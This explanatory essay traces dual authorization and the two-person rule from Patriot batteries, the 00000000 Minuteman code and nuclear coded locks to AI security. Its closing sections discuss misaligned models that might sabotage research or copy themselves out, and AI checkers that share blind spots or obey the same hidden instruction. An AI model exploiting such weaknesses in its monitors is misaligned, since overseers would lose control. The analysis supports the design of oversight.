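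Correcting all this was slow. In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software meant to fix problems from the war. Hawley writes that mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" during the test.

### Taking away the battery's authority to fire

Patriot units operate under the control of the Air Force. Hawley reports that after the F-18 was lost, the Air Force withdrew all of the units' authority to fire, even in self-defense. A battery could then fire only when the Air Force specifically authorized it.

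The new rule gave the decision to people who could see much more of the airspace, but it also made the decision slower. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask and get an answer, and in Hawley's view the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came during the campaign, so nobody found out how many people would have died because of the rule.

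The threshold from the weapons control example, F/(F + L), gives a rough way to compare firing with holding back. Nine of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 82%, were against real missiles. If a mistaken shot kills a two-person crew, F is 2, and the threshold drops below 82% once L, the average number of people a missed attacker would kill, exceeds about 0.44. So if missiles had kept coming and each one that got through had killed even one person on average, firing would have led to fewer deaths than holding back. This estimate counts only deaths and assumes that every shot hits, but it suggests a rule that in practice stopped Patriot from firing was hard to justify for long.

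A narrower rule that let batteries decide about ballistic missiles but not aircraft, as in the Joint Chiefs' example, would not have protected the F-18, because the system had classified it as a ballistic missile. When authority depends on the type of target, whoever or whatever classifies the target also determines who has the authority.

The Army later changed the control software. Hawley explains in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that a feature called Weapon Safe blocks automatic launches, as standby did, but requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. This puts C back into the formula. It is also a better gate than standby because the operator consents to engaging one particular track, and is much less likely to do that while meaning only to get ready.

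The Army also worked to shorten the delay. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) describes satellite radios that connect battalion command centers to the higher headquarters responsible for identifying targets and authorizing fire. A battery that gets an answer quickly loses less protection by having to ask first.

### When people decide on a false picture

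Requiring a person to authorize each shot would not have prevented the best-known mistake in naval air defense. On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The US investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the airliner was climbing along a commercial route, as the ship's own recorded data showed. But crew members told the captain that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending toward the ship. The captain, who was also fighting Iranian gunboats, had less than four minutes to decide whether to fire after first hearing of the possible threat.

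The captain of the Vincennes held the authority to fire and used it deliberately. The ship's equipment tracked the aircraft correctly, but the crew misread the data. The investigators thought stress and a fixed expectation of attack may have led crew members to distort the data without realizing it. The Patriot computers, by contrast, misidentified the object themselves and then acted on that error. When Hawley reviewed two decades of human factors documents on Patriot, he found no mention of the Vincennes, even though the two systems had much in common.

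US forces still sometimes shoot at their own aircraft. *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026) reports that a US aircraft brought down an Air Force F-16 in the Middle East on December 4, 2026, because of what the military called "incorrect targeting". The pilot ejected.

A Navy inquiry gives more detail about an earlier case, in which the cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at Super Hornet jets from the carrier Harry S. Truman on December 22, 2024. Both ships were in the same group in the Red Sea. One missile missed, and the other hit a jet, whose two crew members ejected. Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but didn't fire on it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

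Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reported that the inquiry found the captain's decision to fire neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given the information at hand. The captain had lost track of the situation, and the team in the ship's command information center couldn't correct this. Gettysburg commanded the group's air defense but had rejoined the group only three days earlier, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Because the ship making the mistake was also responsible for coordinating the other ships' air defense, presumably fewer people were in a position to overrule it.

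U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of "forceful backup" among the causes, meaning that people on the cruiser Gettysburg did not challenge a bad decision strongly enough. Some did call for a cease-fire, but others aboard ignored or didn't hear them, and the crew skipped some of the procedures meant to prevent such an engagement, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*.

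## How do coded locks keep nuclear weapons from being armed without orders?

In late 1960, Harold Agnew, a senior scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, joined members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy on a tour of American nuclear weapons sites in Western Europe. The National Security Archive recounts a visit to one airbase from Agnew's later recollection. He saw German fighter-bombers carrying American nuclear bombs, guarded by a young American soldier. Agnew asked the soldier what he would do if the German pilots ran out to take off without permission. The soldier wasn't sure, so Agnew suggested shooting at the bombs.

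Officially, the United States kept custody of these weapons. But the pilots could already choose where to drop a bomb, and only one soldier kept them from taking the authority to arm it too. They could have flown off with a working bomb. President Kennedy, who took office a few weeks later, wondered whether the arrangement "actually conformed to law". According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to allied forces until plans for locks were under way.

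Warhead shipments to allied forces resumed before the locks were ready. *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962) records a meeting on May 1, 1962, where Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric explained that the allies would receive 1,000 more warheads, for a total of about 1,580 by July. The United States had already sold them the aircraft and missiles to carry the warheads, and Gilpatric conceded that this was done in the wrong order. Kennedy gave top priority to locks for the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, and for the time being sent no weapons for Turkish strike aircraft. Officials also preferred not to publish details of how the United States kept custody of bombs on alert aircraft, at least until the locks made that custody more effective.

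On June 6, Kennedy signed the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), which committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser, had set out five options. The narrowest covered only the Jupiters and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert. Kennedy chose the widest, which also covered weapons in Britain and on American aircraft carriers in European waters. Wiesner expected the work to cost $23.4 million and finish in August 1964.

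### Four aims, each harder than the last

Wiesner told Kennedy that a lock could serve any of four aims:

1. Stop a single disturbed person from using a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of US control.
3. Prevent American or allied forces from using weapons without authority in a crisis or in combat.
4. Make weapons useless to an organized group or a foreign power that seizes them.

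Wiesner wrote that each aim posed a harder technical problem than the one before. His memo doesn't include a reason, but the opponents further down the list clearly have more people, time and motive. A disturbed person acting alone may have only minutes before somebody intervenes, and Wiesner thought existing precautions dealt with this case at least in part.

The second aim requires the United States to keep control of the weapons even against an ally who runs the airbase and owns the aircraft. A lock helps only if Americans alone have the code, so somebody has to decide which Americans hold it and where they keep it. Engineers can't settle those questions, and Wiesner left the legal question out of the review.

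A whole military unit is harder to stop. It has its own technicians, its guards may side with its commander, and a commander who is about to lose a battle has a strong reason to use any weapon available. The code therefore has to be kept outside the unit, but it must arrive in time if the president orders the unit to fire.

A foreign power that captures a weapon can study it for months, so keeping the code secret isn't enough. The weapon also has to ruin itself when someone tampers with it. Wiesner advised the White House that this protection needed more development, but that the equipment already available would probably be decisive against disturbed individuals and would deter troops from using weapons without authority.

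It is debatable how much the locks reflected distrust of American forces. Wiesner's third aim explicitly included those forces, and Kennedy's order covered American units in NATO. The computer security researcher Steven Bellovin therefore seems to go too far in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004) when he maintains that the locks were a response to the risk of physical capture, which "had nothing to do with our own launch officers". But worry about allies and invaders helps explain why the locks went to Europe first and to missiles in the United States much later.

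### From combination locks to group codes

General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, visited the weapons laboratories in 1962 and described two locks in *Work Being Done on the Permissive Link* (1962). Engineers at Sandia had a simple combination lock that could go into Jupiter missiles that fall. It would guard against deliberate misuse but not tampering. Scientists at Livermore were designing a lock to withstand both, even if someone stole a complete weapon, but they needed several more years and their design would not fit older weapons.

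Taylor also noticed that the scientists were setting their own goals. Nobody had told them which weapons to protect, how soon, or who in the chain of command would hold the code.

Engineers installed the simple locks first and replaced them over several decades. The Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) describes the coded versions as "supplements to the administrative controls" on nuclear weapons, so the rules about who may do what still applied. The open record gives this rough sequence:

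| Type | Code | What it offered |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | Three to five digits | Some versions let two people each hold half the combination |
| Category A, for missiles | One code of four digits | An electromechanical switch |
| Category B, for bombs | One code of four digits | Control from the cockpit; crews could also relock the weapon |
| Category C | Six digits | A limit on wrong tries |
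| Category D | Several codes of six digits | Group codes, training codes and codes that disable the weapon |
| Category F | Twelve digits | Similar to D, with a longer code |

Many accounts leave out Category C, which may just be a late model of B, and the public lists have no Category E.

Such short codes can be useful because the number of wrong tries is limited. Suppose, for illustration, that a weapon allows ten tries before it disables itself. Someone guessing at random would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a single four-digit code and a 1 in 100 billion chance of finding a single twelve-digit code. If six different six-digit codes all work, as in Category D, each guess is six times as likely to succeed as with one, and ten tries give a chance of about 1 in 17,000.

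Having several valid codes makes it easier to release only some weapons. If each weapon had its own code, a headquarters that wanted to release 50 artillery shells would have to send 50 codes. If all the weapons shared one code, sending it would unlock all of them. A code shared by a group of weapons lets the headquarters unlock those 50 shells with one message and leave the rest of the stockpile locked.

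The Department of Defense describes two further devices that protect against tampering. An active protection system senses an attempt to reach critical parts and automatically damages or destroys them. A command disablement system disables critical parts nonviolently when a person activates it. Not every weapon has these devices.

These devices address Wiesner's fourth aim, but if interference ruins a weapon, an enemy could interfere just to deprive the United States of it. Livermore's scientists were already considering such a saboteur in 1962. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2024), which contains the current rules for the weapons laboratories, requires protection from both deliberate unauthorized use and "denial of authorized use". These two requirements are a security version of the always/never problem, in which an opponent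 may try to cause either failure.

### Two locks, a code and an order

Accounts of nuclear control often run together four different things:

- A *PAL* is a lock in or on the weapon itself, so it stays with the weapon in storage, in transit and in a thief's hands.
- A *coded switch* on the missile or bomber prevents launch or release. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) names two such systems: the Code Enable System, used with strategic bombers, and the Positive Enable System, for intercontinental missiles.
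- An *enabling code* is the number that opens one of these locks.
- An *authorization order* is the authenticated message that directs a crew to use a weapon.

The official terms add to the confusion. The Department of Defense handbook uses "authorization code" for the number a bomber crew must receive before its pre-arming circuit will work, but that number is an enabling code in the sense used here.

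The difference between an order and a code matters most when a crew has only one of them. A crew with a valid order still can't use the weapon without the code. If a crew has the code but no order, it isn't permitted to use the weapon, but the lock no longer prevents it from doing so, and whether the weapon is used depends on the crew.

The president's codes are used to authorize an attack. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) explains that a duty officer at the Pentagon's command center reads out a sequence of letters, and the president answers from a laminated card. A correct answer shows that the order comes from the president or a successor. The command center then sends the crews the chosen attack option and the matching unlock code. The president's card can't unlock a bomb, and neither can the codes in the briefcase that accompanies the president, according to *Permissive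 Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004). The Air Force keeps PAL codes at its bases in encrypted form.

The locks also open at different times. When B-1 bombers stood on nuclear alert, ground crews unlocked the PALs before takeoff, but the flight crew still couldn't use the weapons until they received another code for the aircraft's own switch. For missiles in silos and submarines, according to Blair and colleagues, the PAL is already unlocked before technicians mount the warhead. So the PAL mainly protects a weapon during storage and transport, and another control has to prevent unauthorized use once the weapon is ready to fly.

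None of the four determines the target. The president picks an attack option from prepared plans, and the authorization order only transmits that choice. An open PAL would allow a bomb to explode over any city, including an American one. In the small model, the code adds "detonate" to P(m) without specifying where.

### Switches that guard against accidents

Two switches called stronglinks block a weapon's firing system. Each unlocks only when it receives a *unique signal*, a fixed pattern of long and short electrical pulses. Stronglinks resemble code locks in this way, but they guard against accidents rather than theft.

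Bellovin describes a unique signal of 24 bits. A random burst of 24 bits would match the right pattern about once in 16.8 million (2²⁴) times. But accidents don't always produce random bits. A damaged circuit might repeat the same pulse, which could match a regular pattern of any length, so engineers choose patterns that don't occur in nature. The switch also locks up after a single wrong bit. Bellovin reports that the correct pattern is unclassified.

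Analyses and tests over a wide range of accidents support a failure chance of about one in a thousand for a single stronglink. Meeting the one-in-a-million limit for accidents therefore takes two. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

If one cause can defeat both links, the chance is higher than this product. Engineers give the two links different patterns so that a flaw in one is less likely to affect the other. They also add a *weaklink*, a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that fails at relatively low levels of heat or shock. In a fire hot enough to destroy both stronglinks, the weaklink should already have failed, leaving the weapon unable to detonate. The Department of Defense says that the weaklink should ideally sit next to the stronglink so that both are exposed to the same fire.

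Coded locks, which guard against unauthorized use, came before numerical safety standards for accidents. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) traces those standards to a Pentagon letter of March 1968, and the enhanced safety designs to 1968 to 1972. Work on the standards had begun in 1967, before a B-52 carrying nuclear bombs crashed in Greenland in January 1968.

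### What the military feared and what it gained

American officers strongly opposed the locks at first because, according to Bellovin, they resented the suggestion that the country couldn't trust them and feared that the locks would make the weapons less reliable.

A lock could make a weapon fail because the mechanism broke or because the code didn't arrive. Wiesner dismissed the first risk because the equipment was simple. The second was "a communication and management problem" that could be very simple or very complex, depending on how high in the chain of command the code was held and whether weapons had different codes. Wiesner argued that, in the simplest case, a headquarters could send the code wherever it could send an order to fire, and any control over the weapons required a way to send that order. In an emergency, the president could also release the codes to the American custodians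 in the field, who would then be as ready to fire as they had been without locks.

The argument works for a unit that would have waited for the order anyway. But before the locks, a unit that lost contact could have fired on its own, and with locked weapons and no code it couldn't. The officers were right that the locks took away an ability, and it was the same one that worried Kennedy. Unlike a nuclear unit with locked weapons, a Patriot air defense battery gains the authority to fire when it loses all communications.

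Headquarters can lower the risk of losing the code by keeping copies in more places, but every copy is another chance for misuse. Suppose each site that holds the code has a 50% chance of surviving an enemy attack and a 1% chance of releasing the code improperly. Going from one site to seven raises the chance that at least one copy survives from 50% to 1 − 0.5⁷, or about 99%, but it also raises the chance of an improper release from 1% to 1 − 0.99⁷, or about 7%. These figures are invented, and real sites wouldn't be independent, but changing the number of sites still wouldn't reduce both risks.

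The generals came to accept the locks because they let them put weapons in more dangerous places. NATO expected to need small nuclear weapons to stop a Soviet armored invasion of West Germany. Those weapons had to be near the border, where invaders might capture them in the first days of fighting, or a desperate junior officer might fire one without permission. Bellovin points out that neither could use a locked weapon without the code. The locks made each weapon safer, but they also made it acceptable to spread weapons along a front line, so it's hard to say how much they reduced the overall danger.

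The Navy had much less to gain from coded locks. Its weapons spent most of their time on ships and submarines, where capture was unlikely and no foreign crew had custody. Getting a code to a submarine could also be very hard. Bellovin mentions a radio system for reaching submerged submarines that carries about one bit a minute. At that speed, a twelve-digit code, which is about 40 bits, would take about 40 minutes to send. The Navy relied instead on keys, procedures and the participation of much of the crew. The missile submarines had their own coded control by 1997, more than 30 years after Kennedy's order.

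### How long installation took

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Jupiter missiles in Turkey still had no locks. On Kennedy's instructions, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's explicit permission. This was much the same plan as two years earlier, when Agnew met the soldier at the German airbase. In March 1963, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the European lock program the highest national priority.

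Wiesner's estimate of August 1964 was far too optimistic. In 1974, during a confrontation between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, the Secretary of Defense learned that many tactical weapons in the region had no PALs. Military commanders in those countries reportedly wanted the weapons. It took two more years to finish installing the locks, and in 1981 about half of the locks on American nuclear weapons in Europe were still mechanical.

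The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) also put off a decision on coded locks for the Minuteman missiles at home until officials had considered a feasibility report. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, told the National Security Archive that the missiles had no locking codes until 1977, and separately reported that the Air Force had set the code to all zeros. Bellovin objects that the Minuteman device was a coded switch on the missile rather than a PAL. That distinction is correct, but either kind of lock would be useless if everyone knew the code.

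### What control remains after the codes go out

Once a crew has the right code, the lock no longer restrains them. The danger this creates depends on how much the code unlocks.

Blair and colleagues describe this system for land-based and submarine missiles, which carry over 80% of deployed US strategic weapons. A president who orders a limited strike sends a selective unlock code, which lets crews fire only particular missiles at particular targets. The crews have the keys for the remaining missiles but not the codes, so P(m) stays small even during a nuclear war. A good permission for an AI agent would be similarly narrow, covering one database record instead of the whole database.

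The danger comes from the additional codes the president may send. A missile might fail to launch, a target might survive, or the president might be about to board a helicopter with unreliable communications while another attack is on its way. For any of these reasons, the president might send codes for backup strikes in advance, with instructions on when to use them. The president could also send the universal unlock code, which works on every missile for every crew. The command centers could then order strikes that the president never authorized, and a submarine crew that had lost contact could launch without further orders.

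Relocking the missiles takes far longer than arming and firing them. Blair and colleagues report that land-based crews need two to seven minutes to arm, target and fire their missiles, and submarine crews need 15 to 20. To relock them, the National Security Agency has to issue new codes, and people have to carry the codes and equipment to each base and submarine. This often takes a full day at a missile base. A submarine may need days or weeks just to return to port.

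That is why Blair and colleagues consider control weakest in a limited nuclear war, when the president wants to fire a few weapons, stop, and convince the enemy that the firing has stopped, while hundreds of unfired missiles may be unlocked. In an all-out war, there would be few weapons left to hold back.

Official policy doesn't allow for this weakening. The Department of Defense manual of 1996 states that the requirement for positive control is the same in war as in peace. For weapons assigned to allies, it describes a safeguard that doesn't depend on a code. The American custodians hand over a weapon only after they receive an order through US commanders and the allied unit receives one through NATO commanders. But this arrangement covers only weapons that Americans hold for allied units, and a missile crew has no separate custodian.

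Much about the system is secret. Blair and colleagues show that there would be good reasons to send the universal code during an event that has never happened, but they don't estimate how likely a president would be to send it. A president could reduce the risk by sending codes only for a small set of backup missiles. It would help more if headquarters could relock missiles remotely, and some PALs do accept a code that locks the weapon again. But relocking remotely requires working communications, and the fear of losing communications is the main reason to send extra codes.

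Blair and colleagues therefore propose a change in policy rather than engineering. They want the United States to rely less on limited nuclear strikes and to keep nuclear weapons solely to deter threats to its existence. Defenders of limited options would answer that a president who could choose only between a massive strike and none might face a worse decision. Once the universal code has gone out, the main protection against an unauthorized launch is that no single person can carry one out, because firing a land-based missile still takes votes from two crews.

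## What does a second person add, and when does the two-person rule fail?

Launching a Minuteman III missile normally takes four officers, two in each of two underground launch centers. This applies the *two-person rule*, which requires two qualified people to act or be present together. The rule makes it harder for one mistaken or malicious person to open a gate, but it doesn't separate arming from the choice of a target, because the officers in a crew do the same job.

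### From the order to the launch

Each crew receives the order as a coded message. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996) required both officers to authenticate it before starting to enable or launch a missile. Enabling prepares the missile to accept a launch command. To launch, Wiese explains, the crew must turn a key and three launch switches at the same time. This sends one launch vote, and the missile needs a second vote from another crew.

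The crews also watch one another. Under the 1996 rules, a crew that saw signs of an enable or launch command without having authenticated an order had to start inhibiting the launch immediately. At least two centers in a squadron had to be able to monitor each missile and stop its launch. If only one center could still do so, its launch panel normally held only the code for stopping a launch. Before that center could get its launch codes back in a crisis, a second crew had to join the first, and both crews had to authenticate the order.

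The rules also set a minimum delay for a launch command from a single center, 30 minutes on some missile systems and six hours on another, to give other crews time to notice and inhibit it. The delay suggests that a single center's command could eventually take effect, presumably so that one surviving center could carry out a valid order after an attack. An Air Force code controller told Wiese that "one crew can't launch by themselves", but in 1996 that seems to have depended partly on another crew being available to inhibit the launch.

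A crew might also refuse a valid order. If every launch needed the votes of two particular crews, either one could block it. The Air Force avoids this by having more crews than a launch needs votes, so several crews can override one that tries to stop an authorized launch.

Some invented numbers show why the spare crews matter. Suppose each crew has a 1 in 1,000 chance of voting to launch without a valid order. Each also has a 10% chance of failing to vote when it should, because it is dead, cut off or unwilling. If the crews act independently and no single crew can block the others, the results are:

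| Rule | Chance of a launch without an order | Chance of no launch after a valid order |
|---|---|---|
| One crew decides | 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| Two particular crews must both vote | 1 in 1,000,000 | 19% |
| Any two of five crews must vote | About 1 in 100,000 | About 0.05% |

Requiring a second vote makes a wrongful launch much rarer, but it nearly doubles the chance that a proper launch fails. With three spare crews, both failures become much rarer than with one crew. Spare crews therefore partly solve the always/never problem, at the cost of their salaries.

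But all five crews act on the same order. If a false order passes authentication, a fifth crew is as likely to obey it as the first. The officers check only whether an order is genuine, so adding more officers doesn't protect against a reckless president.

### Why the unlock code left the launch center

The two-person rule originally required both officers to stay awake and watch each other. Blair (2015), a former launch officer, writes that crews slept on duty anyway and that the Air Force knowingly ignored it.

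Strategic Air Command, which ran the missile force, wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. Each crew would then be on duty more often, so the command decided to let one officer nap. That would have left the other officer effectively alone with everything the center needed to send a launch vote.

According to the command's official history for 1977, which Blair quotes, engineers solved the problem by removing the launch enable code from each center, which ended its "independent launch capability." They also installed a new panel that could enable a missile only after the crew entered an unlock code, which arrived with the launch order. Neither officer had the code before then, even if one was awake while the other slept.

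Blair's better-known claim is that before this change the panel had always been set to 00000000, and that every crew knew it. When the House Armed Services Committee asked about the story, the military denied that anyone had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (January 2014).

Blair replied with the Air Force's own technical manuals. The June 1973 edition gives 00000000 as the normal setting of the panel's code switches and includes a picture of them at that setting. Its launch checklist includes a step for a crew member to turn the enable switch but none for entering a code. The March 1978 edition includes that step, and Blair says it is the first edition since 1962 to mention unlock codes.

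These manuals settle most of the dispute. In 1973 the switches normally stood at eight zeros, and by March 1978 crews needed a code from outside. Blair's claim that the switches stayed at zero during a launch has good but less direct support from the missing checklist step and crew members' memories. The Air Force may have meant something narrow by its denial, for instance that the zeros were only a switch setting and the equipment held the real code. Even so, the crew would have had the code within reach, as the command's own history describes.

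The manuals give no reason for the zeros. In a 2004 essay quoted in *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence*, Blair wrote that Strategic Air Command chose them to get around the safeguard, because it worried more about delays to a wartime launch than about an unauthorized launch. Bellovin was "not particularly surprised" by the zeros, given how much the Pentagon feared that a lock would stop a weapon from working. As Bellovin pointed out, the panel was a coded switch rather than a PAL, so it couldn't have protected a warhead removed from the missile.

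Bellovin suggests another reason for the change. In 1977 Blair published an article on the danger that someone could seize a missile silo, and officials apparently reacted quickly. This explanation and the official history's account may both be true, since taking the code out of the center would help against an intruder as well as a rogue officer.

Using real launch codes takes more work than leaving them set to all zeros. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Minot Airmen Update ICBM Launch Codes*, changing the codes means visiting the missile sites, a process that can take up to 20 hours.

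By 1996 the safety rules allowed one officer at a time to sleep, except when the materials for authenticating an order were out of their locked container, somebody might have compromised the codes, the blast door was open, or visitors of most kinds were inside. The rules thus required a second person to be awake mainly when one person could do the most harm.

### How much two checks are worth

Suppose a check misses a bad action with probability q. If a second check is equally good and fails independently, both miss it with probability q². At q = 10%, one check lets through 1,000 of every 10,000 bad actions, while two let through 100.

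Now suppose something can defeat both checks at once, such as a forged order or a shared misunderstanding. Let c be the probability of that shared cause, and r each check's miss rate when the cause is absent. Then one check misses with probability

q = c + (1 − c)r,

and both miss with probability

c + (1 − c)r².

The second expression can never be smaller than c. Improving the checks reduces r, and adding more of them replaces r² with r³ or r⁴, but neither changes c. In the table, each check's miss rate stays at 10%, and only how much of it comes from a shared cause varies.

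| Probability of a shared cause | Bad actions missed by one check, per 10,000 | By two checks | By three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 182 | 107 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 526 | 501 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If a shared cause makes every checker miss the same 5% of errors, the second check removes about half the misses and the third almost none. The third checker's time would be better spent finding out what fools the first two. Weapons engineers apply the same reasoning when they give the two stronglinks in a bomb different signal patterns.

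Two checkers can share failures without ever meeting. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a result by Knight and Leveson that human teams working independently make correlated mistakes. A model by Eckhardt and Lee attributes this to cases that are hard for everyone. For example, suppose a reviewer misses 5% of bad actions in the easy nine-tenths of cases and 55% in the hard tenth. The overall miss rate is still 10%. But two such reviewers both miss

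0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² ≈ 3.3%

of bad actions, over three times the 1% that q² would give. Nearly all of these joint misses are in the hard cases, which may well include the most dangerous ones.

A second person can also make the first less careful. If each reviewer relaxes because they expect the other to look, each one's miss rate goes up. If one careful reviewer working alone misses 10% of problems, a pair does worse once each of them misses more than about 32%, since 0.32² is just over 10%.

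The missile force has also had failures with a shared cause. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in July 2008, three members of a Minuteman crew at Minot Air Force Base fell asleep in a rest area while they had classified launch code devices with them. The Air Force said that the devices were in locked containers and that their codes were out of date and unusable. It barred the three from missile work and disciplined six other officers. The third person added no protection because all three were asleep, and people on the same crew tend to get tired at the same time.

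In 2014, Air Force investigators caught 34 missile officers cheating on the monthly tests they took to stay certified. The Air Force eventually decertified 92 officers, according to NTI's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes*. Cheating on an exam is much less serious than an unauthorized launch, but the two-person rule assumes that both people are qualified, and officers who copy the same answers may not know enough to catch each other's mistakes.

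The q² formula fits deliberate wrongdoing worst of all, because an officer who wants to break the rules can look for a willing partner.

### Dual authorization for computers and AI models

Computer security has the same rule under the name *dual authorization*. Two authorized people must approve certain commands before a system will run them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes this rule in a widely used catalog of security controls. NIST advises organizations to consider rotating these duties so that the same two people have less opportunity to collude. It also tells them to weigh the risk of requiring two approvals where public safety depends on an immediate response.

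Each organization decides which commands need two approvals. A company could therefore adopt the control and leave its most dangerous command off the list.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-person rule to the weights of advanced AI models, the learned numbers someone would need to steal to copy a model. Security Level 5 (SL5) is meant to withstand the most capable states, and the draft's assumed attack is comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft calls for dual authorization especially for operations on these models or on the cryptographic keys that protect them. When an operation involves weights, at least one of the two people must hold the highest of the draft's five clearance levels.

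A company could enforce this by dividing a secret so neither person has all of it, as with some early mechanical locks on nuclear weapons. The draft also requires two authorized people to be present at all times in rooms where staff can work with protected information.

Thiergart and colleagues consider dual authorization particularly important because private companies can't vet employees as thoroughly as governments can. They leave open whether private vetting is good enough for SL5. If a foreign intelligence service can get one agent through a company's vetting, it can probably get a second through. Weak vetting is then a shared cause of both infiltrations, which affects the arithmetic above.

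The draft's rules for equipment are more cautious. A network link between two facilities must pass through two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that one supplier's flaw doesn't defeat both. The draft also calls for a physical limit on how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights, which should prevent theft even if other measures fail. That limit would still slow down two custodians if both were working for another country.

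Version 0.1 of the standard, published in March 2026, is a preliminary draft, so it isn't evidence that any AI company works this way. It classifies misaligned AI models, which might sabotage research or copy themselves to outside systems, as insider threats, but it doesn't yet include measures designed specifically for them.

### Two people to confirm a biometric match

The European Union's AI Act includes a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces from a camera with a database. Under Article 14(5), an organization may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it (European Commission, *Article 14*).

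A large exception covers systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum when the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match in these areas can get someone arrested or deported, so the rule may be absent where it would matter most.

The second person may also be less independent than the rule suggests. Recital 73, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the consultancy DATUREX, allows both people to come from the same organization and one of them to be the system's operator. Checking separately should keep the first person's opinion from swaying the second, but a blurred photograph or a close lookalike can still mislead both because they see the same picture next to the same suggested name.

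Organizations don't have to follow the rule yet. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act so that it applies to this kind of system from December 2, 2027. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

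### Can one AI agent check another?

A company that runs many AI agents could save a great deal of staff time by having a second agent approve what the first proposes. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Security Priorities* that agent review gives weaker assurance than two people would. They say dual authorization works because the reviewers know different things and make relatively uncorrelated errors. Agents trained on similar data are likely to have the same blind spots, and the same malicious input may fool both. They recommend human review, limits enforced by hardware or mathematically proven security properties as more independent checks.

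Some of these authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security testing or tools for overseeing agents. Much of their argument still holds up when tested against measurements.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on test questions and found that pairs of models often gave the same wrong answer. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, did so on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although they had no publicly stated connection. More accurate models also had more correlated errors. So replacing a checker with a better model may reduce q while increasing the share of the remaining misses that fall in c.

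*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave a legal exam to 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model's 90.5%.

Under dual authorization, however, one refusal is enough to block an action, so the relevant measure is how often every checker misses, not how often the majority does. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all 15 failed together on 1.6%. Adding the other 14 models to the best one therefore reduced misses from 9.5% to 1.6%. But if each of the 14 had independently caught just half of the misses that reached it, only about 1 question in 170,000 would have got past them all. Letting any of 15 models block an action would also block many harmless ones.

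The evidence about models from different developers is weaker than it appears. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 46 hard science questions. In one comparison, an OpenAI model and a Claude model both got only 12 questions wrong, and their tendency to choose the same wrong answer was not statistically significant. However, four models all failed on six of the 46 questions. Measured confidence in the shared wrong answers was high, so asking the second model how sure it was would not have exposed them.

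Exam questions are also a stand-in for the real task. An approver has to notice that an agent is about to delete the wrong records, perhaps after reading the agent's persuasive explanation. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) reports that in one setting, AI judges' rate of confident errors rose from 1.5% to 7.9% when the wrong answers were elaborately written. The paper leaves open whether the layers protecting an agent fail independently enough to provide real assurance.

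Gekker and colleagues' argument is strong for two copies of the same model. If both copies read a document with a hidden instruction, whatever works on one will probably work on the other. A person reading the same document might miss the hidden text but is unlikely to obey it. A checker from another developer that sees only the proposed action, not the document, would be harder to fool in the same way. A model paired with that checker could be better than two people at the end of a night shift, but we can't tell from exam scores which pair is better.

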